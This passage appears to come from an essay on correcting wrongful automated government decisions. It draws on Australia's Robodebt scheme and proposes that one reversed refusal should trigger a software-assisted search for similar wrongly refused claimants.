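- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate a systemic problem and report to the Attorney-General, who must put the report before parliament.
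- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that involve a significant point of law or have significant implications for policy.

Kyrou is confident that these mechanisms would have brought Robodebt's illegality into the open, and thinks the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. As head of the tribunal he has some stake in that judgement, but the mechanisms do address what went wrong, especially the secrecy. They also depend on a few senior people noticing a pattern and choosing to pursue it. As he describes them, they mainly affect future cases, and none obliges an agency to search for the people it has already wronged.

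Software could do most of that search. In the earlier example, D wrongly refused 120 people whose cases both auditing systems then passed, and only 36 of them complained. Suppose 60 of the 120, including 18 of those who complained, were refused because of old addresses. Once an officer reverses the woman's refusal and records the cause, A1 can search D's logs and list every refusal for which the register was the only evidence of the claimant's address. If there are 900 of these, officers could telephone everyone on the list in about 150 hours and find the 42 people who were wrongly refused because of an old address but never complained. If officers read files at random instead, they would find about two errors in every thousand.

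A single reversal should start the search and require the agency either to appeal within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to everyone it fits. While the agency decides, it should stop refusing people on that ground alone. The reversal shouldn't automatically overturn the other 899 decisions, because most of them are correct and the reviewer may have made a mistake.

The agency could still avoid a ruling by giving in to anyone who looked likely to win, as the Australian government did with the first woman who took it to court. Kyrou accepts that an agency could settle a case before the new senior panel decides it, though the president could still alert ministers and refer the problem to the council. The search for similar cases should therefore begin whenever the agency changes a decision after a complaint, even if nobody has ruled that the decision was wrong.
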